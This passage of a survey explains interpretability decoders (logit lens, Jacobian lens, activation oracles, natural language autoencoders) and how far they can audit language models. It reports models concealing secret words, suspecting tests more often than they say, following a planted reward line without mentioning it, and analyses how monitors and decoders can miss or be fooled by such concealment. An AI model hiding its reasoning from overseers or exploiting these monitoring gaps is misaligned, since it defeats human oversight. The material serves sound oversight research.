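Tracing can reveal an unanticipated cause, but only for an output that someone has chosen to explain. The output need not be suspicious, as the rhyme shows. But there are far too many ordinary outputs to trace, so researchers choose ones that already seem interesting. Goel and colleagues could study harm pressure because they had compared the same questions with and without the harmful statement. A person who saw only one of the wrong answers would probably have assumed the model didn't know the answer.

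A variable that has not yet affected the output is even harder to find. Suppose a model represents that it is being tested, but gives the same answer it would have given anyway. Its representation of being tested has almost no influence on the answer, so attribution ranks it low and pruning removes it from the graph. The same variable might still determine what the model does in a situation nobody has tried.

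## Decoders that list words or answer questions

A decoder turns an activation directly into words, so it may reveal a variable that has barely affected the output. Some decoders produce a ranked list of single words, while others are language models that answer questions about the activation. With either kind, researchers don't have to collect example texts for a feature and guess what the texts have in common.

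### Reading a middle layer with the output vocabulary

A language model already has a way to turn an activation into words. After the last layer, it multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix, W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same step to the activation h at a middle layer:

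logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling of an activation before the last step.

The logit lens assumes that every layer represents a word along the same direction, so it works best near the end of the network. Suppose a middle layer represents "spider" as (1, 0) and later layers rotate this to (0, 1). If the rows of W_U for "the" and "spider" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the logit lens will list "the" for an activation that means "spider".

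One remedy, the tuned lens, trains a linear map for each layer so that the list matches the model's final prediction. But this training favours the final prediction, which anyone can already see, over the steps that led to it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compared several lenses on a question that required Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to identify Mars and then give its colour. From about 38% of the way through the network, the tuned lens ranked "red" first and "Mars" lower.

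### The Jacobian lens

The main subject of their paper, which came out in July 2026, is a new method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It calculates the correction between layers from the model's own weights and activations instead of training it. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final activation after a small change to one number of an earlier activation. For layer l, the J-lens uses an average Jacobian:

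J_l = E[∂h_final,t' / ∂h_l,t]
lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h))

E averages over every position t, every position t' at or after t, and about 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. In the toy example, J_l is the rotation that turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), so the lens lists "spider".

The averaging separates what an activation means from how the model is using it in a given context. When a prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, an activation for "spider" pushes the output towards "8". In a story it might push towards "crawled". Averaged over many contexts, these specific effects tend to cancel out, leaving a general tendency to say "spider". The J-lens therefore lists words that an activation inclines the model to say, whether or not it is about to say them.

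Some of the lists contained judgements that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Sonnet 4.5 processed a protein's raw sequence, the list included the protein's biological function. When it processed faulty code, the list showed that the model had detected the bug. For the prompt "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the numbers 21, 42 and 49 topped the list in successive layers of Claude Opus 4.5, in that order.

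In another case, an automated auditor gave Opus 4.5 fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model's reply ignored the results, as if it had overlooked them, but the list at a position inside them included "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison". The model had apparently taken the results for a prompt injection, text planted to manipulate it.

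Gurnee and colleagues chose these examples because they were interesting. To compare the methods more systematically, they built six sets of prompts that each required a known intermediate step. The J-lens recovered more of these steps than the logit lens or the tuned lens on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two.

### Swapping and removing words

To test whether the model uses the words on the list, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one word for another inside the activation. Let v_s and v_t be the J-lens directions for "spider" and "ant", and let V be the matrix with these two columns. The new activation is

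c = V⁺h
h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, measures how much of each direction the activation contains, and σ swaps the two amounts. The rest of the activation stays the same. After this swap, the model's output for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs was 6.

On 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The swap might have replaced the answer directly if the direction for "spider" already contained some of the answer "8". To check this, the researchers swapped either the intermediate word or the answer at different depths. Swaps of the intermediate word took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by a difference of about 17% of the network's depth, so the model seems to have used "spider" before it had computed "8".

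A listed word can affect the model's output on one task but not on another. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" was on its list whatever the task. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they made the same swap and asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Testing the swap on only one task would therefore be misleading about whether the model uses the variable in general.

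The J-lens can also miss a variable that the model is using. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. But numbers appeared on the J-lens's list only when a question required the model to report the length or work with it.

The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. The heaviest version of this ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero but barely affected performance on multiple-choice knowledge tests or judgements of sentiment. It harmed performance on maths problems much less when the model could write out its working. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the listed words act as a workspace for flexible reasoning, while more routine processing happens elsewhere.

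### What a word list leaves out

Most of the activation lies outside the active J-lens directions. In the middle layers, about 25 of these directions are typically active at once, and together they explain at most 10 percentage points more of the variance in the activations than the same number of random directions would.

The small part that the J-lens covers has a disproportionate effect on what the model can report. Gurnee and colleagues built directions for concepts without using the J-lens and split each into a part that a few J-lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part held only 6% to 7% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping the first part for that of another item put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder, scaled to the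 same size. The remainder still matters for other purposes, as the line lengths show. They also found that most SAE features lay outside the part the J-lens covers, and many of those tracked syntax or other bookkeeping.

The lens gives usable word lists in layers from about 38% to 92% of the network's depth. In earlier layers the lists are mostly noise, and in later layers they show the next token. The researchers do not know whether the early layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether they contain such content and the lens fails to read it.

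The J-lens can also name only what a single token names. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate entries, and a person has to notice that they belong together. The paper includes a method for longer phrases but describes it as needing improvement. The list also doesn't show how its words relate. "Fake" could mean that the search results are fake, that the user is lying or that the model's own answer is invented, so the list doesn't distinguish representing a variable from believing it. An entry can also stand for a general area of meaning. After the model had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the J-lens gave "whale", "submarine" and "ocean".

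Two later versions make the lists cleaner. *R-Lens*, a post on the Alignment Forum, changes the backward pass that calculates the slopes so that errors spread less, and reports clearer readouts in early layers. In the October 2026 *Circuits Updates* from Anthropic, Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey describe the J++ lens, which builds on this change. Because some positions in the text contribute very noisy slopes to the average, the J++ lens groups the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster and combines them with learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. It also filters out tokens that appear spuriously. The result is still one linear map per layer, and in their tests it found intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens. However, it is still limited to the vocabulary, and the tests again used steps the researchers knew in advance.

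The method may not work on every model. *J-Lens*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a failed replication on GPT-2, in which the logit lens did better in all 11 layers tested. Using 150 text sequences instead of 30 barely changed the result. One measure, the rank of the correct answer, is a poor test of the J-lens, since Gurnee and colleagues found that it predicts the next token worse than the other lenses. But according to the post, the J-lens also lost on the task where its theory predicts success. GPT-2 is far smaller than the Claude models, and nobody has established how large a model must be for the method to work. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* concludes that the J-lens has clearly found something significant, but warns against giving too much weight to explanations devised after the results were known.

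### From word lists to answers

A decoder that writes sentences could specify what is fake and who thinks so. Two methods from 2024, Patchscopes and SelfIE, get such sentences from an ordinary language model. They insert the activation into a second prompt, such as "The name of the city is", and have the model continue it. They need no training if the same model supplies the activation and the answer. However, the scoring of Patchscopes is generous, because researchers usually insert the activation into each layer in turn and count a success if any output contains the right answer.

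Pan, Chen and Steinhardt instead trained a decoder for the task, which they called LatentQA (2024). They took activations from conversations in which a hidden instruction told a chatbot to behave a certain way, for example like a pirate. The decoder learned to use these activations to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?"

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this approach to a much wider range of questions. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study, which the researchers fine-tune with about a million examples of three kinds:

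- questions about hidden instructions, from the LatentQA data
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether its sentiment is positive, from seven existing datasets
- requests to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations

The third kind needs no human labels, because any text supplies the answers. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, took about 10 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip.

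The oracle's prompt contains a row of placeholder tokens, one for each activation, followed by the question. At an early layer, the researchers add an activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

h' = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (30, 0), the result is (3, 4) + 5 × (1, 0) = (8, 4). If v were (3, 0), the result would be the same. The rescaling keeps the input within the range the oracle can handle, but it removes each activation's overall strength, so the oracle receives only its direction.

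The hardest tests used models with information that appeared nowhere in the text. In a version of the game Taboo, a model gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In a test with hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best such method scored 52%. On three of four auditing tasks, oracles matched or beat the best alternative of any kind.

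### Could the text alone produce the answer?

A decoder's fluent answer about an activation may contain nothing new to the investigator. Suppose a prompt mentions the United States, and a decoder reports that the activation is about a country whose currency is the dollar. The decoder might have read the currency from the activation, or it might have recovered only the words "United States" and supplied the rest from its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) makes this argument and tests it in three ways. The paper defines privileged information as information that one can learn from a model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs.

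They first gave the decoder model the original text instead of the activation. On six sets of factual questions from earlier studies, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64% correct from the text. A LatentQA decoder also scored 64% using activations, and Patchscopes scored 38%. A high score therefore did not show that the method had found information that was not already in the text, as with the probes for a chatbot user's age and gender.

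Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations. An ordinary Llama that read only these imperfect reconstructions matched or beat the LatentQA decoder on four of the six sets. The decoder could therefore have succeeded by recovering the prompt, although this does not prove that it did.

The third test required knowledge that only the model under study had. The researchers invented people, gave each one a country, a favourite food and other attributes, and trained the model on their biographies. They then passed activations from questions about these people to a decoder that had never seen the biographies. When the attributes fitted the names, the LatentQA decoder got the country right 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes, its accuracy fell to 3%. When both the names and the attributes were fantasy, every score was zero.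 The decoder had therefore probably guessed from the names in the first version.

They also ran the reverse test, in which a decoder trained on the fantasy biographies read activations from a model that was not. A faithful decoder should have scored zero, but the LatentQA decoder gave the attributes from its own training 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. Even so, the decoder was attributing facts to a model that had not learned them.

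Karvonen and colleagues replied by rebuilding the test with shuffled attributes. They trained their oracles on activations from the original model, then applied them to a copy that had learned the biographies, with only a person's name in the prompt. Accuracy on the open models rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with all three kinds of training data, and reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. The secret-word game is a stronger reply, because the word is in neither the prompt nor the oracle's training data for that model.

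These results refute the strongest version of the objection, that decoders only recover the input. They don't help much in judging a single answer, because an oracle that can sometimes extract information the model has beyond its input may still have guessed that answer from the text, and the two kinds of answer look alike.

### How far to trust an answer

An oracle would be more useful if it could indicate when it was guessing. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that theirs often answers when its confidence is low, because they did not train it to express doubt. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested several ways to measure confidence from outside. The tests used the secret-word game with 20 possible words, 100 prompts and three versions of the question, which gave 6,000 cases for each of four oracles.

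The simplest method asks the oracle for its confidence from 0 to 100. A second method asks the original question 20 times with some randomness and measures how often the most common answer comes up. In a third, forced choice, the researchers calculate the oracle's probability for each of the 20 words and take the highest. AUROC here measures how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones:

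| Oracle | Accuracy, free answer | Accuracy, forced choice | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, repeated answers | AUROC, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The oracle's stated confidence was useless for judging whether its answers were right. On Gemma 2 9B, it wrote "100" almost every time, although about four in five of its answers were wrong. On Qwen3.6-27B, it tended to give higher numbers when it was wrong. Repeating the question and checking how often the same answer came back worked much better. In one pair of examples, the oracle gave 100% confidence for both a right and a wrong answer, but it repeated the right one in 75% of samples and the wrong one in only 10%.

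Agreement between repeated answers measures only how consistent the oracle is. An oracle that makes the same mistake every time will give the same wrong answer in all 20 samples.

The gap between free answers and forced choice shows how much the form of the question matters. In nearly all its wrong free answers, the oracle used none of the 20 words and instead wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing, often copying the word from the question. In a third to a half of these cases, the oracle picked the right word under forced choice, so it had more information than it wrote down. The choice of wording can also inflate a published score. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each of their secret-keeping tests and reported the result from the better one, though they chose it using separate validation data.

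Results also depend on which layer the activation comes from. When Torrielli and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy was 41% at a layer three-quarters of the way through the network and 6% at one halfway through. An investigator who tried only one layer and one question could easily conclude that the model had no secret.

### An oracle that learns to ignore a word

Training an oracle on the very model it will inspect sounds like an obvious improvement, but it can do harm. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five words secret: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They then trained oracles on activations from three sources. For models that had trained only on the game and gave helpful hints, the oracles named the secret word this often:

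- 94% after training on the original model, which had no secret
- 71% after training on a model with a different secret
- 35% after training on a model with the same secret

The loss was specific to the word. When a model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, an oracle trained on the "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. An oracle trained on the "moon" model did the reverse.

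The oracle did not say the secret word, but a linear probe on its late layers could still identify the word well above chance. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the fine-tuning from a group of middle layers, the word's probability rose again. One plausible explanation is that the oracle learned to disregard the word because it was in the background of every training example but was almost never the right answer. They did not identify the mechanism that suppresses the word.

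The 94% result also calls for caution. In some of the tests, the activations came from text in which the model was giving hints, so an oracle that recovered the hints could have guessed the word. Recovery was harder for models that refused to discuss the secret, and the oracles differed less on those models. The study covers five words in one small model.

If the explanation is right, though, an oracle might be worst at reporting a model's most constant assumptions. Karvonen and colleagues train each oracle on the ordinary version of a model, so anything that this version represents all the time, on every topic, could become background in the same way.

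### Searching without a suspicion

The question "What is the secret word in this text?" presupposes that there is a secret word. An oracle that never expresses doubt will usually supply one, even for a model that has no secret. Investigators can guard against this by asking the same question about a model that they know has no secret. They can also ask an open question, such as "Can you describe what is happening in this text?", which Karvonen and colleagues used in one test. But Jakkli and colleagues, in a 2026 study that Torrielli and colleagues discuss, found that about half of the free answers on safety tasks were too generic to check. Forced-choice questions are more accurate and, unlike a probe, require no labelled examples, but the investigator must still name the variable and list the possible answers.

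The J-lens works without a question and takes only one matrix multiplication per layer, but it produces a lot of output. The ten top words at each of 500 positions, in the 14 usable layers that Gurnee and colleagues sampled, come to 70,000 entries. Searching these for "fake" or "secret" means starting with a hypothesis. A better approach for discovery is to rank words by how much more often they appear in the output for one model than for another. Gurnee and colleagues compared a model before and after training meant to make it more honest, and "ethical", "truth" and "transparent" were among the words that became more frequent. For their later experiments, however, they kept only words that matched a list of terms about ethics and reflection, which would have removed words on any unexpected topic.

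Both kinds of decoder handle variables without names poorly. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has a feature for the last digit of the year before a journal's first volume, which no single token names. A word list might show a digit at the right position, but not what the digit refers to. An oracle could in principle explain it in a sentence if someone thought to ask, and natural language autoencoders are designed to produce such a sentence without a question.

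## Decoders that describe an activation unprompted

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of text without needing a question. It then turns the text back into an activation, and training rewards text that makes this reconstruction match the original. Unlike an SAE, which has to rebuild activations from a fixed dictionary, an NLA can write any sentence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced the method and applied it to several Claude models.

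### From an activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two models, both made from copies of the model under study. The first, the activation verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt with an instruction to describe an activation. The researchers replace the embedding of a placeholder token in this prompt with the activation h, multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer writes an explanation z of up to about 500 tokens. The second model, the activation reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It takes z as input, and a small learned map turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of h, written AR(z).

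Both models train to minimise

loss = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

where E averages over activations from a large body of text and over the explanations that the verbalizer might write for each one. The researchers first scale every activation to length 1, so an NLA, like an oracle, receives only an activation's direction. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − loss / E‖h − h̄‖²

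Here h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error was 0.15, the NLA would explain 70% of the variance.

Nobody has to name a variable or label an example to train these decoders, but the loss doesn't require their explanations to be true, or even readable.

### Training the two models

A fresh copy of the model writes nonsense when used as the verbalizer, because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a token. To give training a warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut ordinary texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize each one. The verbalizer learned to produce the summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage alone, the reconstructions typically explained 30% to 40% of the variance.

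The prompt for the summaries asked Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the cut and to list the four or five features it would use to predict the next words. It also suggested kinds of feature, such as genre, unfinished syntax and expected content. Opus 4.5 saw only the text, so each summary was one model's guess about another's processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces "unknown biases", which they did not study carefully. They used mostly ordinary text instead of chats, hoping that Opus 4.5 would have less to second-guess when the text contained no assistant. The summaries' format, short paragraphs with bold headings, persisted through the rest of training, and less visible habits may have persisted too. If Opus 4.5 never listed a certain kind of variable, the verbalizer began with no practice in describing it.

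In the second stage, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and each earns a reward:

r = −‖h − AR(z)‖²

For the open models, the researchers used a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO, which compares each reward with the others in its group. If four explanations in a group receive rewards of −0.30, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.20, the average is −0.25, so the update makes the last explanation more likely and the first less likely. At the same time, the reconstructor takes an ordinary regression step that brings its output for each explanation closer to h.

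A further term discourages the verbalizer from drifting into a private language:

objective = average reward − β × KL(current verbalizer ‖ reference model)

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so the penalty grows as the verbalizer's choice of words departs from the reference model's. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) used β = 0.01 for Qwen3-8B, with the verbalizer's starting version as the reference. The warm start also helps keep the text readable. In early experiments without it, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as the variance explained rose.

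By the end of training, the NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance. Each doubling of the number of training steps added about the same amount. For Gemma 3 27B, raising the variance explained from 38% to 71% took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, by the outside developer ceselder, reports a similar rise, from 53% to about 78% after 800 steps.

Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute. At 500 tokens per explanation, explaining every position in a 10,000-token transcript would take 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider much longer transcripts impractical. For *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) generated 4.7 million explanations to find which positions are most useful to an auditor looking for prompt injection or concealment. On three of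 four datasets, explaining 5% of positions was nearly as likely to produce an explanation about the threat as explaining all of them. But the researchers already had these threats in mind, and an unexpected variable might appear at other positions.

Averaging the activations over many tokens first, as in turn-averaged SAEs, also saves money. Bazzani and Mossing found that averaging made it easier to see that Qwen3-8B had invented a fact, because the signs lasted for the whole invented passage. But averaging made a secret word harder to find, because the word appeared mainly in explanations from the start of the model's turn.

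### Accurate reconstructions from false sentences

A good reconstruction means that the text contains what the reconstructor needs. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that it guarantees nothing about what a human reader will learn. Suppose the verbalizer follows a rule σ that swaps words, writing "king" for "queen" and "queen" for "king", and the reconstructor reverses the swap before reading. Then

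AR(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = AR(z)

so every reconstruction score stays the same, although a person reading the text would now be misled. The proof does not show that training produces such swaps, and the warm start and the KL penalty probably make a wholesale one unlikely. It does rule out using a high score, by itself, as a certificate that people can rely on the text.

An experiment by Zhang and Turner, which Denamganaï describes, suggests that training does little to favour truth in practice. They gave one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B a warm start on implausible explanations. After training, it explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for an ordinary NLA. A language model judged 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary NLA, whose figure had fallen from 21% as its reconstructions improved. The judge may have been too strict, but the comparison suggests that the explanations'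 plausibility came mostly from the warm start.

Sviatoslav Chalnev independently developed nearly the same method and reached a similar view. Chalnev's LessWrong post, *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, describes a decoder and an encoder for Qwen3-8B that started from oracle-style training instead of summaries. Given only a description, the encoder produced an output that was closer to the right activation than to any other in a set of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases. Yet the descriptions often got details wrong. For a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, the decoder wrote about Sarah giving away marbles.

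Chalnev thinks the high retrieval score mostly confirms that the cycle works. The text only has to put the encoder into a state like the original, which a rough guess at the input does well. Chalnev also warns that this decoder, like an activation oracle, may add conclusions of its own, such as the answer to a sum.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual claims by reversing them and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. The reconstruction sometimes depended on a claim's wording even though the claim was false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues more generally that an explanation can contain enough information to reconstruct an activation without describing it accurately.

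### Which claims to believe

Even the best NLAs often make false claims. One NLA quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a prompt about a rabbit and a carrot that contained no such phrase. To learn when this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 then extracted every checkable claim about the text, judged whether it was true and recorded how specific it was.

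Claims about themes were true more often than claims about details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the explanation had the right subject but included the false claim that the passage mentioned *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a set of royal annals. Most false claims were similarly related to the text but wrong in their specifics.

The researchers also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often a claim about the final token had already appeared. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. Recurrence is useful but not conclusive evidence, because neighbouring activations share most of their context and the verbalizer could make the same mistake about all of them.

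A third test measured how much the reconstruction error rose when one claim was deleted. Deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims on a related subject raised it more than deleting unrelated ones. These differences appeared only in the averages and were too noisy on a single text to show which claims were true.

The share of false claims stayed roughly constant throughout training. Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce it by adding a reward for claims that a language model could verify. Fifty extra training steps with this reward made the claims substantially more accurate, with little harm to most other measures. But when they applied the reward throughout training, the verbalizer learned to avoid errors by writing vaguely.

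All of this evidence concerns claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Claims about the model, such as that it suspects a trick, are more interesting, but no transcript can confirm them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language summary of the research, advises readers to look for themes instead of relying on single claims, and to corroborate what they find with other methods. Anthropic has done this in audits, where NLAs suggested that Claude models suspected they were being tested more often than they said so.

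### Looking for a hidden code

The two halves of an NLA might also pass information through features of the text that people overlook, such as the order of the paragraphs or an odd choice of synonym. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. These changes reduced the variance explained only slightly, and the reduction did not grow during training. The reconstructor was therefore relying mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

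Making the explanation coherent by removing contradictory claims hurt reconstruction much more, as did condensing it to two or three sentences. Both rewrites remove information, so the drop does not prove that there was a code, but it does suggest that some of the contradictory claims helped the reconstructor. When a verbalizer can't determine which king a text mentions, naming several might improve the reconstruction, even though most of the names must be wrong.

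These tests would also miss a code that operates on meanings instead of wording. If the verbalizer regularly wrote "marbles" for apples, a French translation would preserve the error and the reconstructor could still correct for it. Denamganaï looked for private conventions by giving explanations to a reconstructor from a different NLA. When the task was to tell true descriptions from false ones, Qwen2.5-7B's own reconstructor did no better with its partner's explanations than the outside one. Gemma 3 12B's own reconstructor did better than the outside one by about 12 percentage points, but the advantage disappeared once the true descriptions were paraphrased.

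The verbalizer could also help the reconstructor by openly copying the input text. NLAs do this to some extent, since their explanations sometimes quote whole sentences. They cannot copy everything, because the explanations are shorter than many of the texts. Bazzani and Mossing found more copying when they gave the verbalizer activations from 12 consecutive positions. The longest run of tokens that its explanation shared with the text averaged 11.2, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary NLA. A separate reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, without an explanation, explained 64% of the variance. An explanation could therefore score near 70% while telling the reader little beyond what the recent text contains.

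### Editing an explanation to change behaviour

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can edit an explanation and test the effect on the model. They pass both versions through the reconstructor and steer the model along the difference:

Δ = AR(z_edited) − AR(z_original)
h_new = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on the couplet in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". At the line break, the explanation for Opus 4.6 also mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and applied the resulting vector at that one token. At sufficient strength, the model stopped ending its line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some of the other lines were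 odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. It consistently changed the rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the NLA was trained at the layer in which earlier researchers had located the plan. The failure in Opus 4.6 may therefore be due partly to reading the wrong layer.

The edited explanation contained the word "mouse", so the vector may simply have made the model more likely to write about mice. A second experiment avoided this problem. Its system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Without the code, Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number, but with it the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited explanations for the token at the end of the code so that even numbers were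 "penalized" instead of "rewarded", and averaged the vectors from five explanations. Steering with the average at only that token produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did, and every answer was still a number.

The edit did not name the answer, so this is better evidence that the model used what it represented about the reward. But changing the size of the reward or small details of the prompt could reverse the model's choice, and the experiment apparently does not replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

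Neither experiment proves that the original sentence described the activation accurately. Adding a vector from "rabbit" towards "mouse" might steer the model towards mice even at a token where the verbalizer's mention of a rabbit was false. A stricter control would be to edit claims known to be false and check whether those edits had less effect.

### When a reader of activations can beat a reader of transcripts

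An auditor usually has the transcript as well, so an NLA is worth using only if it adds something to it. Denamganaï borrows a framework from the study of emergent communication, which examines how artificial agents develop shared signals. In one kind of game, a speaker describes an object and a listener has to recreate it, as in NLA training. In another, the listener has to pick the right object out of a set of similar ones. Oversight is more like the second game, because an auditor has to distinguish a true account of the model from a false but plausible one, but NLA training never rewards an explanation for ruling anything out.

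To define what an auditor can learn, let π be everything that happens inside the model as it processes an input, and A(π) the set of statements that are true of it. Suppose the auditor sees evidence X(π), which might be the transcript or an activation. The statements that this evidence settles are those true in every case that would have produced the same evidence x:

A_X(x) = ∩ {A(π′) : X(π′) = x}

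For example, two models might read the same question with the same hint and give the same answer, although the hint influenced only one of them. Their transcripts would be identical, so an auditor couldn't tell from a transcript alone whether the hint mattered. An auditor who also has an activation can do better if the activation reveals something the transcript doesn't.

For a fact Y that the transcript does settle, information theory gives a limit like the one for SAEs:

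I(Y; z) ≤ I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; transcript)

The explanation cannot contain more information about such a fact than the activation does, and the activation cannot contain more than the transcript does. But activations can add information about what training put into the model's weights, such as a secret goal, because an auditor cannot read this from the transcript.

Denamganaï tested facts of the first kind on 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and 93 with Gemma 3 12B. A language model wrote a short true account of part of each conversation, then up to eight false versions that changed one or two claims. A second model tried to pick out the true account using the transcript or the NLA's explanation of one activation near the end. Because false versions can give themselves away, Denamganaï measured how much the right evidence helped compared with evidence from another conversation:

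gain = (score − score with the wrong evidence) / (1 − score with the wrong evidence)

For example, a score of 0.615 against 0.563 is a gain of 12%. The gains were:

| Evidence | True account as first written | True account paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| NLA explanation, Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| NLA explanation, Gemma 3 12B | 26% | 25% |

The same explanations were much more useful for identifying which conversation an account described. For Qwen, the methods that could do this from the explanation or the activation gained 58% to 74%. This fits the confabulation study, in which themes were more reliable than details. The NLA may not be the only reason details are missing, since a linear probe on the activation itself gained only 17%. A single activation near the end of a conversation may not hold those details in an accessible form.

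A second test used a fact that the transcript doesn't reveal: whether a hint had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Denamganaï determined this by asking each question again without the hint. The activation contained this information, since a linear probe on it separated the two cases with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.73 for Qwen and 0.76 to 0.87 for Gemma, depending on the set of questions. But the verbalizer left it out. None of the NLA's explanations mentioned a hint, and no method that used them gained more than 8%.

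These results come from two small models, with one public NLA for each, and from one position in each text. An explanation at another position might have mentioned the hint. Replacing the NLA with the logit lens or an activation oracle did not close the gap either, although Denamganaï gave the oracle only the generic request "Describe this text."

Bazzani and Mossing got a more favourable result on Qwen3-8B. They asked the model to guess a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of a person writing in English. With almost every wording of the question, the model did better when it read NLA explanations of the text than when it read the text itself. As with SAEs, the explanations can be easier to use than the text despite the limit on information. The text did contain many of the clues, since the larger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from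 the text alone.

The native-language result is encouraging for the search for unanticipated variables, because the explanations revealed a fact about the writer that the model itself could not reliably report. It is less clear that this information came from the activation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the descriptions for this NLA's warm start, and the verbalizer may have learned from them to predict such facts from topic and style.

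### What may not fit into words

Bazzani and Mossing suggest three reasons why an explanation might omit something useful. The activation may not contain it. The activation may contain it, but mentioning it may do little to improve the reconstruction. Or mentioning it would help, but the verbalizer has not yet learned to do so.

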